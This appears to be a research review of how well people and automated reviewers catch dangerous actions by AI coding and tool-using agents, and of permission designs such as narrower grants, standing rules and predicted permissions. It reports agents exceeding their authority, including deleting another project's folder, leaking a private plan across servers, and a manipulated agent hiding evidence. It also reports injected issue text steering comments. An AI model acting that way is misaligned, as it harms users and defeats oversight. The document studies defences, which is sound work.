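Researchers gave modified Android phones to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% of these came when the user had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off. Android displayed its GPS icon for only 0.04% of location requests.

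Earlier research had identified 12 permissions as sensitive enough to need a prompt. Apps made an average of 213 requests an hour for these permissions, so asking the user every time was impractical.

At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used one of those permissions, and said whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. Their most common reason was that the request was unrelated to the app's purpose. They would have blocked 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% from invisible ones.

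Participants made these judgements after the fact, so those who blocked a request in the survey did not have to put up with an app that stopped working. Some may also have misunderstood why an app needed the data.

The result most relevant to "always allow" comes from cases where the researchers asked the same person twice about the same app and permission. The two answers matched only 51.3% of the time. If people blocked 35% of requests at random, two answers would match about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), so for these participants a saved answer predicted the later one roughly as well as a guess.

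When Wijesekera and colleagues compared only cases in which the app was also equally visible, agreement rose to 83.5%. People had a fairly stable opinion about whether an app could use their location while they were using it, but not about whether it could use their location in general.

A grant for an MCP tool has the same weakness as the first policy because it also ignores the circumstances of each call. It is unknown whether one extra fact about the session would improve grants for agents as much as visibility did for phones. The phone result comes from a subset of a small sample, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the gap between them.

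### One person's attention, several programs

Many programs compete for the same person's attention, though habituation is usually described as something that happens between a user and a dialog. Böhme and Grossklags developed the idea of competition for attention in a 2011 paper. In a talk on it, *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Böhme argued that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt harms everyone else who needs the user's attention. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on someone other than whoever caused it.

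Developers have little incentive to limit prompts, because adding one takes almost no effort and may even protect them from blame, since the user agreed. The harm comes later, when the user dismisses an important warning from another program. Böhme's suggested remedies included a tax on using people's attention, similar to taxes on pollution.

In *Micro-Costs*, Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) extend the point beyond security. They argue that demands on attention that are each too small to complain about together lead to worse decisions and a general sense that things are badly run, and that the law has largely ignored them. Their argument is theoretical, but cookie banners are an obvious example.

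The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent is connected to several servers. Suppose the document server's author leaves out the hint that marks `docs.search` and `docs.read` as read-only. A client that applies MCP's defaults strictly may then prompt the user to approve every search. This does little harm to the author, but a user who has approved forty searches is less attentive when the prompt for `mail.send` appears, even if the mail server's author labelled everything correctly.

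Agents have one advantage over the wider web, which is that a single client displays every approval prompt in a session, whereas no one controls all the dialogs a person sees in a day. The client's developer could count the prompts, see which tools cause most of them, and decide which are worth interrupting the user for. A server's author can't do this because MCP doesn't expose the other servers.

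### Designs that helped

The best evidence on redesigning a dialog comes from Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' other two experiments. In the first, 2,277 people believed they were reviewing online games. One site displayed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. Some people saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of the o's.

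With the ordinary dialog, people installed the suspicious version almost as often as the genuine one. The researchers then tested designs that drew attention to the publisher's name. Some were purely visual, while others made the user wait a few seconds or interact with the name before continuing. The last column below comes from the experiment with the repeated dialog, where the same designs drew attention to the status field.

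| Design | Installed genuine software | Installed suspicious software | Followed the new instruction at once after many repetitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dialog | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and five-second delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the field | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the field | 60% | 32% | 74% |

The delay roughly halved suspicious installations and hardly affected genuine ones, which is what a designer wants, since a dialog that discouraged both equally would only be an obstacle. The bright text also worked well at first, but after many repetitions it was no better than the ordinary dialog. Testing a new approval prompt for agents only on people who have never seen it could therefore easily overstate how well it works.

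Some people noticed the clue and installed the software anyway. Of the 96 people who had to retype the suspicious name, 31 installed the software, and 23 of those 31 could pick out the odd name afterwards. In earlier trials, some people said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Users of an agent might similarly rely on the client's automated reviewer.

The second experiment replaced the installation dialog with a request for permission either to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. The effects were similar in size, but with only 573 participants, most could have been due to chance. Extending the delay from five seconds to ten did not help. With the longer delay, 7 of 37 people granted access to all their files, but only 8 of 34 granted the harmless request to store a cookie. People apparently gave up on the dialog rather than judging the request better.

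All these designs slow users down. The median user took 37 seconds to complete the first swipe, but under five seconds after practice. Even then, swiping added three or four seconds to each dialog, or about six minutes per hundred dialogs. That delay is minor for a few serious decisions but irritating when repeated for forty searches.

The design of a dialog can also make people's decisions worse. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested cookie dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. When the dialog had a highlighted "select all" button, participants accepted cookies for more purposes, were less able to recall what they had chosen, and regretted it more often. Farronato and colleagues found that hiding the other options behind an extra click was the most effective way to push people towards sharing data. A client that displays "Always allow"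 prominently and puts narrower choices in a submenu would probably get more blanket approvals for the same reasons.

The other main approach is to reduce the number of prompts. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that asking once for each combination of app, permission and visibility would have produced an average of 34 prompts in the first week. Limiting these prompts to requests that actually exposed sensitive data would have reduced the average to 29, and they expected far fewer in later weeks. They did not show people these prompts, so the study did not measure how well people would answer them.

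### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Browser warnings are much rarer than agent prompts. In Akhawe and Felt's data, the Chrome installations that showed any SSL warning showed fewer than four each over about five weeks. An agent that asks about every call can show four prompts while fixing one bug. The encouraging results for malware warnings therefore come from interruptions that are uncommon and almost always right, conditions that agent prompts rarely meet.

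Malware warnings and approval prompts also differ in what triggers them. A browser displays a malware warning because it has evidence against a particular site, and designers wrote the warning to discourage people from continuing. A client in manual mode displays an approval prompt because of the kind of tool, whether or not anything looks wrong. Most of these prompts are false alarms, since a careful user would approve them. They are more like licence agreements and Android's installation page, which people mostly accepted without reading. A prompt that appears only after an automated reviewer has flagged a problem is closer to a malware warning, if the reviewer is usually right.

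Making users look at the key field is also harder with agents. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues chose an installation dialog partly because only the publisher's name could reveal a problem. In a tool call, the important part might be the recipient of an email, one line of a script or a sentence in the middle of a long comment. Highlighting works when the designer knows where the danger will be. It would be impractical to make people retype a two-page document before the agent posts it, and a five-second wait would not give them time to read it.

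Expertise could help more with agent prompts than it seemed to with browser warnings. A programmer can recognise a destructive command that most people wouldn't understand, and often knows what the agent should be doing. But this only helps if they read the prompt, and people who are confident they can repair the damage may take more risks.

The largest difference is where the evidence appears. The publisher's misspelled name was visible on the screen, but the evidence of a cumulative violation, such as the `report.csv` case, is in earlier steps. Designs that restore users' attention can therefore help with local violations, such as a wrong recipient, but they can't show history that the client leaves out.

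Wijesekera and colleagues' phone study comes closest to this situation, because participants' judgements depended on circumstances that an ordinary permission record did not contain. But the missing fact in that study was simply whether the app was visible, while an agent's earlier reads can involve several servers and dozens of outputs. The study also left open how to handle requests that arrive when nobody is looking at the screen, which is now a problem for scheduled agent tasks too.

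## How often do people catch a dangerous agent request?

The research on browsers and phones suggests that people will approve most of what an agent asks for, and usage figures from Claude Code fit that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%. Neither figure measures how many of the approved requests were dangerous. In a large experiment that directly tested whether people catch dangerous commands, they stopped only about one in seven.

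### What an approval rate can show

Even careful users would approve nearly everything, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones because they want the agent to do something else. Users who caught every dangerous request would approve 96.9% of prompts, and users who caught none would approve 97.0%. People's ability to spot danger can't change the approval rate by more than the share of requests that are dangerous.

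Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A reviewer can approve almost everything and still be selective. In tests reported in March, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions, yet it stopped 83% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

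The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is also weak evidence of growing fatigue. Refusals fell by more than half, but the models improved over those months, and auto mode gave people who disliked prompts an alternative. The later figure may come from different users answering prompts about different commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They evidently don't click "yes" to everything, and they engage with some dialogs much more than others. But someone may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in a plan than in a single command.

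### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted some in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

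The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how often each side caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
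| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance matters little. The margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way.

The middle column shows that the testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, compared with about 16 expected if the two sides' catches had been unrelated. This suggests that those commands were harder for people to recognise too. Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

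Testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. This looks like habituation, although each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

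Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands out of six, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking "yes", and others may not have understood the commands. OpenAI, which offers a similar automated reviewer in Codex, says users approve commands they don't fully understand because of a lack of expertise and reviewer fatigue. Showing fewer prompts would help with fatigue but not with expertise.

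Anthropic hasn't reported how many ordinary commands the testers refused, so there is no way to tell whether the 143 who blocked the planted command recognised the danger or were just quicker to refuse commands in general.

### How the design may have affected the result

The testers probably did worse at catching dangerous requests than people would at work. They had no code or data of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing terrible could happen in a study. They also didn't know the project, which makes it harder to tell whether a command is out of place.

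In the earlier browser experiment with a bank's website, people who used their own passwords were about 17 percentage points more likely to heed the warning than participants overall. A similar increase here would still leave users approving most of the dangerous commands.

Other features of the test probably made the testers more likely to catch the dangerous command. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, although these testers may have concentrated on the coding. The planted command was clearly dangerous, and it replaced a prompt that belonged to the task, so it may have looked out of place. A real attack or a mistake by the agent would usually fit the task better. Every tester also saw a dangerous command within one session, while a real user might go months without seeing one.

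Anthropic calls the participants professional testers in the text of its post, but the caption of a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces calls them developers. If many of them rarely used a command line, experienced programmers might do better.

The effect of using shell commands is harder to predict. People might catch more bad requests made through MCP tools, because a prompt to post a comment or send an email is easier to read than a line of shell code. But the danger in a shell command is usually visible in the command itself, whereas a cumulative violation isn't visible in any single request, and people using the conventional prompt in the four-interface study approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

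Anthropic's commercial interest matters most for the comparison between the testers and its reviewer. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic decided which results to publish, and its reviewer is built to block clearly dangerous commands. The reviewer did less well on the 52 real actions, where the question was often whether the user had agreed to something. Anthropic conceded in March that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, a group the experiment didn't test separately.

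Willison noted that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through, but agreed that it was a better safeguard than constantly asking people. That conclusion is fair for obviously dangerous shell commands. The broader finding that most people approved something they should have refused is more likely to apply in other settings than the exact 13.6% figure.

### People who know that they should look for danger

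People catch a much larger share of dangerous requests when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them, roughly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

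The kind of threat made a large difference:

| Kind of command | Share of threats missed |
| --- | --- |
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Making a lasting change to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading things outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players missed the two kinds of request most relevant to a data leak about three times as often as obviously destructive ones. A command to delete everything looks alarming during any task, but many harmless tasks also involve reading a file or contacting a website.

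Some players caught threats by refusing too many commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt, even though the game was about refusing dangerous ones.

The players chose to take part, and many probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the game had attracted attention. The commands also differed from Anthropic's, so the two catch rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the game suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one, and that they miss such commands at work partly because they have no reason to look.

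People doing visual searches also become far more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Researchers have found this effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and have had trouble reducing it. Reading a prompt isn't the same as searching an X-ray, but the conditions are similar because almost every item is harmless and the reviewer has to keep looking.

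### What developers say they do

Unlike the experiment and the game, surveys reach people who use agents in their own work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
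| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check write, delete or privilege requests more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

One interviewee said it was exhausting to read and answer each request. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly.

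The respondents' rules of thumb are sensible. Almost all of them (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access, and 67.3% were less likely to allow something that didn't match the task. In the tracker example, a user following these rules would allow `docs.search` and `docs.read` but question `issues.comment`, which is a write and isn't needed for a summary. But if the user had asked the agent to reply to the people who reported the bugs, a comment would be expected, and the user would only have reason to question it because it's a write.

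The 76.6% figure is also encouraging for people who allow reads permanently and keep the prompts for writes, though it measures only whether people say they look harder at writes, not whether they refuse the bad ones. Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one kind. By kind, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

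That last category is the closest any of this research comes to studying calls between MCP servers, and developers reported giving it the least scrutiny. But it is broad enough to include both fetching a public web page and emailing a private document, and developers may have been thinking of harmless actions like the first.

Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't seem to be much more careful about approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used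 agents, which suggests that heavier use doesn't fully explain it.

Surveys about attention also get inattentive respondents. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because the person had finished implausibly fast.

### What people report and what they catch

The 47.7% who say they read carefully may be telling the truth, even though testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies covered different people, and someone can read a prompt carefully without recognising the danger. But even if 47.7% of Anthropic's testers had read carefully and nobody else had blocked anything, the careful readers would have caught fewer than three in ten dangerous commands. Careful reading is therefore either rarer than people report or much less effective than they assume.

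Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured confidence and performance in the same people. An agent wrote code for 36 participants, who each completed six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants had been warned in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

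Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. People may therefore sense that they checked less thoroughly than usual, even when they are wrong about the result. They also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

Unlike most of the evidence on expertise, this study found that programming skill helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, but the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no visible difference.

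Participants seemed more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that one alarming experience wouldn't keep a user alert for long.

All of this concerns finished code, which people can run and test before accepting. An approval prompt usually gives them less to check and interrupts other work.

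### What people notice without a prompt

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people notice that an agent has been compromised. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI. Each completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had manipulated. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants didn't approve or refuse tool calls.

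The rate was 8.6% for people who saw a single notice about risks at the start, 20.0% for those who saw a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% for those interrupted by an alert when the output was suspicious. According to the paper, only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Before starting, 75.9% of participants said they often checked an AI's output.

The interrupting alert helped most when the output was easy to check. For web searches, it raised the detection rate from 9.8% to 50%. In the email task, where the agent sent out private information and deleted the evidence, it raised the rate from 9.3% to 15%. That task is the most like the tracker example, because the final output gave the user little evidence of the problem.

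The paper gives group sizes of about 100 each in one place, but 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower rates probably refer to single tasks rather than people. The order of the three designs is plausible given earlier research on warnings, but the size of the differences is uncertain.

The number of people who felt that something was odd may also differ from the number who would have rejected the action. Some of them might have approved it anyway, as some participants did in the experiment with the misspelled software publisher, while a prompt showing the outgoing email might have alerted people who noticed nothing without one.

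### Which people and requests the studies cover

| Source | People | What they judged or reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, usage figures | Claude Code users | Real prompts and plans, with no measure of how many were dangerous |
| Anthropic, experiment | 1,053 paid testers | One planted dangerous command each |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | Coding agents' commands, about a third of them threats |
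| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewed and 115 surveyed software practitioners | Their own habits with permission requests |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers who use coding agents | How often they approve seven kinds of action without close review |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python skills | Finished code, some of it with hidden defects |
| Li, Dai and colleagues | 303 people recruited online | Whether they had noticed anything odd after a task |

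None of these studies measured how often people catch a harmful cross-server write in real use. Most of the evidence comes from programmers and concerns code or shell commands. Much less of it covers people who use an agent for mail and documents, although a leak between servers could affect them just as badly.

Anthropic has one comparison of harm in real work. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users and their work. Anthropic also doesn't separate MCP tool calls from shell commands, so it's unclear how many of those actions carried data from one server to another.

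## Do narrower grants, standing rules or plan approvals work better than asking at every call?

People who answer many approval prompts catch few of the dangerous ones. Asking less often helps only if the client still requests approval for the calls that matter. Some evidence supports four ways of doing this, though it favours some more than others. Grants limited to particular data and destinations look promising, but mostly in tests run by their designers. Rules that users set in advance let through more unwanted actions than asking at every call.

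| Method | What the user decides | When the client asks again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower grant | That a tool may run within limits, such as one folder or recipient | When a call goes outside the limits |
| Standing rule | How to treat every action with a certain consequence, such as spending money | Whenever the rule is "ask" |
| Predicted permission | Some individual requests, from which software learns | When the prediction is uncertain |
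| Plan approval or checkpoint | A whole plan, or a batch of finished steps | When the plan changes, or at the next checkpoint |

### Narrower grants

VS Code already lets users limit some grants to one session or one folder. A session limit would stop the leak in the tracker example only if the user had allowed `issues.comment` in an earlier session. If the user had allowed it ten minutes before, for a genuine bug report, the grant would still let the agent send the private plan. To catch that call, a grant has to limit what the agent can send and where.

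Conleash, the system that Li and colleagues built, does this for MCP tools. It intercepts each call before it reaches the server and describes it by four properties:

- where the data comes from, such as one file, its folder or anywhere on the computer
- where the data goes, such as the agent's context, an internal network or the public internet
- whether the data is sensitive
- what the call does, such as reading, writing, deleting or running code

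If *s*, *d*, *t* and *e* stand for these properties of the call, and *s*′, *d*′, *t*′ and *e*′ for the limits of a saved grant, the grant covers the call only when

(*s* ⊑ *s*′) and (*d* ⊑ *d*′) and (*t* ⊑ *t*′) and (*e* ⊑ *e*′),

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". A grant to read files in a project folder therefore covers another file in that folder, but not a deletion there or a file elsewhere.

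When no grant covers a call, Conleash shows the user a prompt with several scopes, such as this file only, its folder or the whole project. The user's choice becomes a rule for later calls. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. Conleash blocks calls that break a prohibition, whatever else the user has allowed. Data marked as sensitive stays marked when the agent transforms it, for example by compressing a file.

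In the tracker example, suppose the user had let the agent post non-sensitive text to the tracker. Once the agent has read the plan with `docs.read`, its context contains sensitive text, so under Conleash's rules the comment would exceed the grant and trigger a prompt. This depends on Conleash classifying the plan as sensitive. Conleash would also prompt the user about a harmless comment written after the agent had read the plan, because it marks the whole context as sensitive.

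Limiting a read grant to one folder might trigger a prompt earlier. If the user had granted access only to a folder of bug notes, the client would ask before the agent opened a product plan stored elsewhere. But if `docs.read` accepts only a document's ID, the call doesn't show which folder the document is in.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 scripted sessions involving 13 real MCP servers. It decided correctly at 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

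Conleash got every step right in 82.6% of sessions with several servers, compared with 96.1% of sessions with one. A language model translates each call into the four properties, and it sometimes described similar calls inconsistently, which caused unnecessary prompts. Some prohibitions also failed because the system's rule language couldn't express them. For example, the rules couldn't distinguish internal from external addresses, so Conleash couldn't enforce a ban on inviting external people to calendar events.

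The correct answers in this test came from simulating the same kind of consent that Conleash enforces. So the test shows that Conleash applies its own definition of a limit accurately, but not that users would set the same limits.

A second test used 50 real sessions from six developers working with MCP tools in VS Code. Li and colleagues labelled 291 of the 1,435 calls as going beyond what the developer had authorised, and Conleash detected 278 of them. In one session, the agent worked in one project and then deleted a folder in another.

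"Always allow" detected none of the 291 calls, which follows from how it works. Claude Code's auto mode detected six, but it looks for actions that are risky in themselves, not for departures from earlier consent. The comparison shows that the two kinds of check catch different things, but it is weak evidence of which prevents more harm, because many of the 291 calls may have been what the developer wanted.

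The sessions averaged about 29 calls, of which about six crossed a limit. Asking only at crossings would remove roughly four-fifths of the prompts, not counting false alarms or the prompts needed to create the first grants. The language model took 4.69 seconds to describe each call, which adds over two minutes to an average session and offsets some of the time saved. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing the descriptions in advance would remove most of this delay.

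In a user study of Conleash, 16 people each did three tasks with it and three with an ordinary choice of "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited version. Conleash ran 41.9% of calls without a prompt because an existing grant covered them, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. In separate tasks with a live agent, it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. The other three were vague, such as a request not to touch someone's photos.

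These results are good evidence of convenience but weaker evidence of safety, because detecting a crossing only produces another prompt, and only 3 of the 16 participants said beforehand that they read prompts carefully. Rarer prompts might get more attention, but people's preference for limited grants doesn't show that they would refuse a dangerous call when prompted again.

Conleash also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", and Li and colleagues excluded malicious servers from the threats it handles. An agent can also stay within a limit without doing what the user asked. If the twelfth issue told the agent to post the same insulting comment on all the others, every comment would contain only public text and go to a permitted place. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

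*AC4A* (2026) describes another system of narrow permissions, in which a user can ask for access to, say, the calendar for July. A language model turns the request into a formal permission, which the user can review and edit before it takes effect. Each application has to supply a list of its resources and actions, so the author of every MCP server would have to write one.

Many small grants can also be hard to withdraw. In AC4A, permissions can overlap, and removing one doesn't end access that another still covers. If someone had allowed `docs.read` for a folder and later for the whole document server, they could delete the second grant and the agent could still read the folder.

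### Standing rules

With standing rules, the user decides before the agent starts how it should handle actions with certain consequences. Yan tested four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The user set each to "allow", "ask" or "never". Such rules are attractive because people don't have to understand tool names, and one rule covers similar tools on every server.

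In the tracker example, `issues.comment` and `mail.send` would both fall under sending or publishing. A "never" rule for that category would stop the plan from reaching the tracker without interfering with the summary, but it would also stop the agent from emailing the summary to a colleague. An "ask" rule would produce the same prompt as before. In the version Yan tested with users, actions outside the four categories ran automatically, including changes to existing calendar events. If `docs.write` were treated the same way, it could edit a file without a prompt.

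In the study, run in August 2026, 113 US adults who did not work in software each supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant took the same 18 actions for everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight required actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set a rule for each of the four categories before the day began.

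| | Approval of every call | Automated review | Users' own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on decisions and setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but participants who used them blocked fewer unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with call-by-call approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Setting the rules used up some of the time they saved, so the net saving could have been due to chance. It might grow over a longer period, since people would set the rules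 only once.

Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 unrequested actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133. The assistant therefore carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of them with a person's explicit approval.

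That doesn't explain the whole result, because people who approved every call also saw a prompt for each unrequested action. Those who had written rules were more likely to say yes to all seven:

| Unrequested action | Approved: every call | Approved: automated review | Approved: users' own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
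| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Part of the difference may arise because people who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get the last question, which left a more willing group to answer it. But this can't explain all of it. Even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their "allow" and "never" rules settled, they would still have approved 54% of the 245 actions, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every call.

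Yan's study can't determine the rest of the explanation. People who have just set up rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk and treat the prompt as a formality. Or an unrequested purchase may stand out more among routine requests, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations. But the group with automated review saw few routine requests and still approved much less than the group with rules, which counts against this second explanation.

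That group's results also suggest that fewer, better-chosen prompts may not make people careful. Seven in ten of the prompts the group saw were for unrequested actions, and participants approved almost half of those.

The breadth of the categories helps explain why so many people chose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the requested airport ride along with the lounge pass, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions across the group. Both actions that involved private information were unrequested, but participants couldn't know in advance what requests would come up that day, and 23 of the 35 still chose "ask" for that category.

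Some people hesitated to set a rule even when they seemed to have a firm view. Before the task, participants said how they would treat two examples from each category. In 22 cases, someone answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, but only 11 of these led to the matching rule. When prompted, participants also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had previously said the assistant should never take on its own initiative.

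Yan concludes that "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, so it is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". Yan suggests that an interface could warn users of this by showing examples of the prompts each rule would produce. Software could also detect repeated approvals for one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone, which would be closer to Conleash's grants than a broad standing rule is. The study didn't test either idea.

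Nobody in the study had real money or data at stake. Some unrequested actions were arguably helpful, but leaving out the call to the airport makes the gap in approvals slightly wider. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample showed a similar gap of 25.0 points compared with approving every call. The results apply most firmly to these four broad rules, and more specific ones might lead fewer people to choose "ask".

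Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who had blocked the least, so asking users how they felt about the permission system would not have revealed the problem.

Standing rules also depend on software that assigns each tool to the right category. Yan built a classifier that does this from a tool's name, description and expected arguments, and tested it separately from the user study. Under simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of other tools stopped unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. Because the classifier doesn't use the arguments of individual calls, it can't distinguish a comment about a bug from a comment containing the plan.

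### Predicted permissions

Software can also learn from a person's earlier answers and respond to similar requests for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an imagined assistant should share particular data with particular tools, such as a tax program or a travel-booking service. Participants could answer yes or no for that occasion, or choose "always share" or "never share".

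The researchers then built a model to predict a person's "always" and "never" answers. It uses a language model that reads the person's earlier choices and details such as age and attitude to privacy. It also draws on the choices of people with similar preferences.

The model predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse, and refused 14.8% of those they wanted to grant. When it answered only if its confidence was very high, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only about 26% of requests and would have left the rest to the user.

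The baseline for these figures is about 69%, the share of answers in the data that were "always share". A program that said yes every time would have reached that accuracy, but it would also have granted everything people wanted to refuse. The model was right 66.9% of the time with no earlier choices to learn from, and 77.7% of the time with choices from just one to four requests.

The test also excluded every answer that applied only once. Those may well be the difficult cases, where people wanted to keep deciding for themselves.

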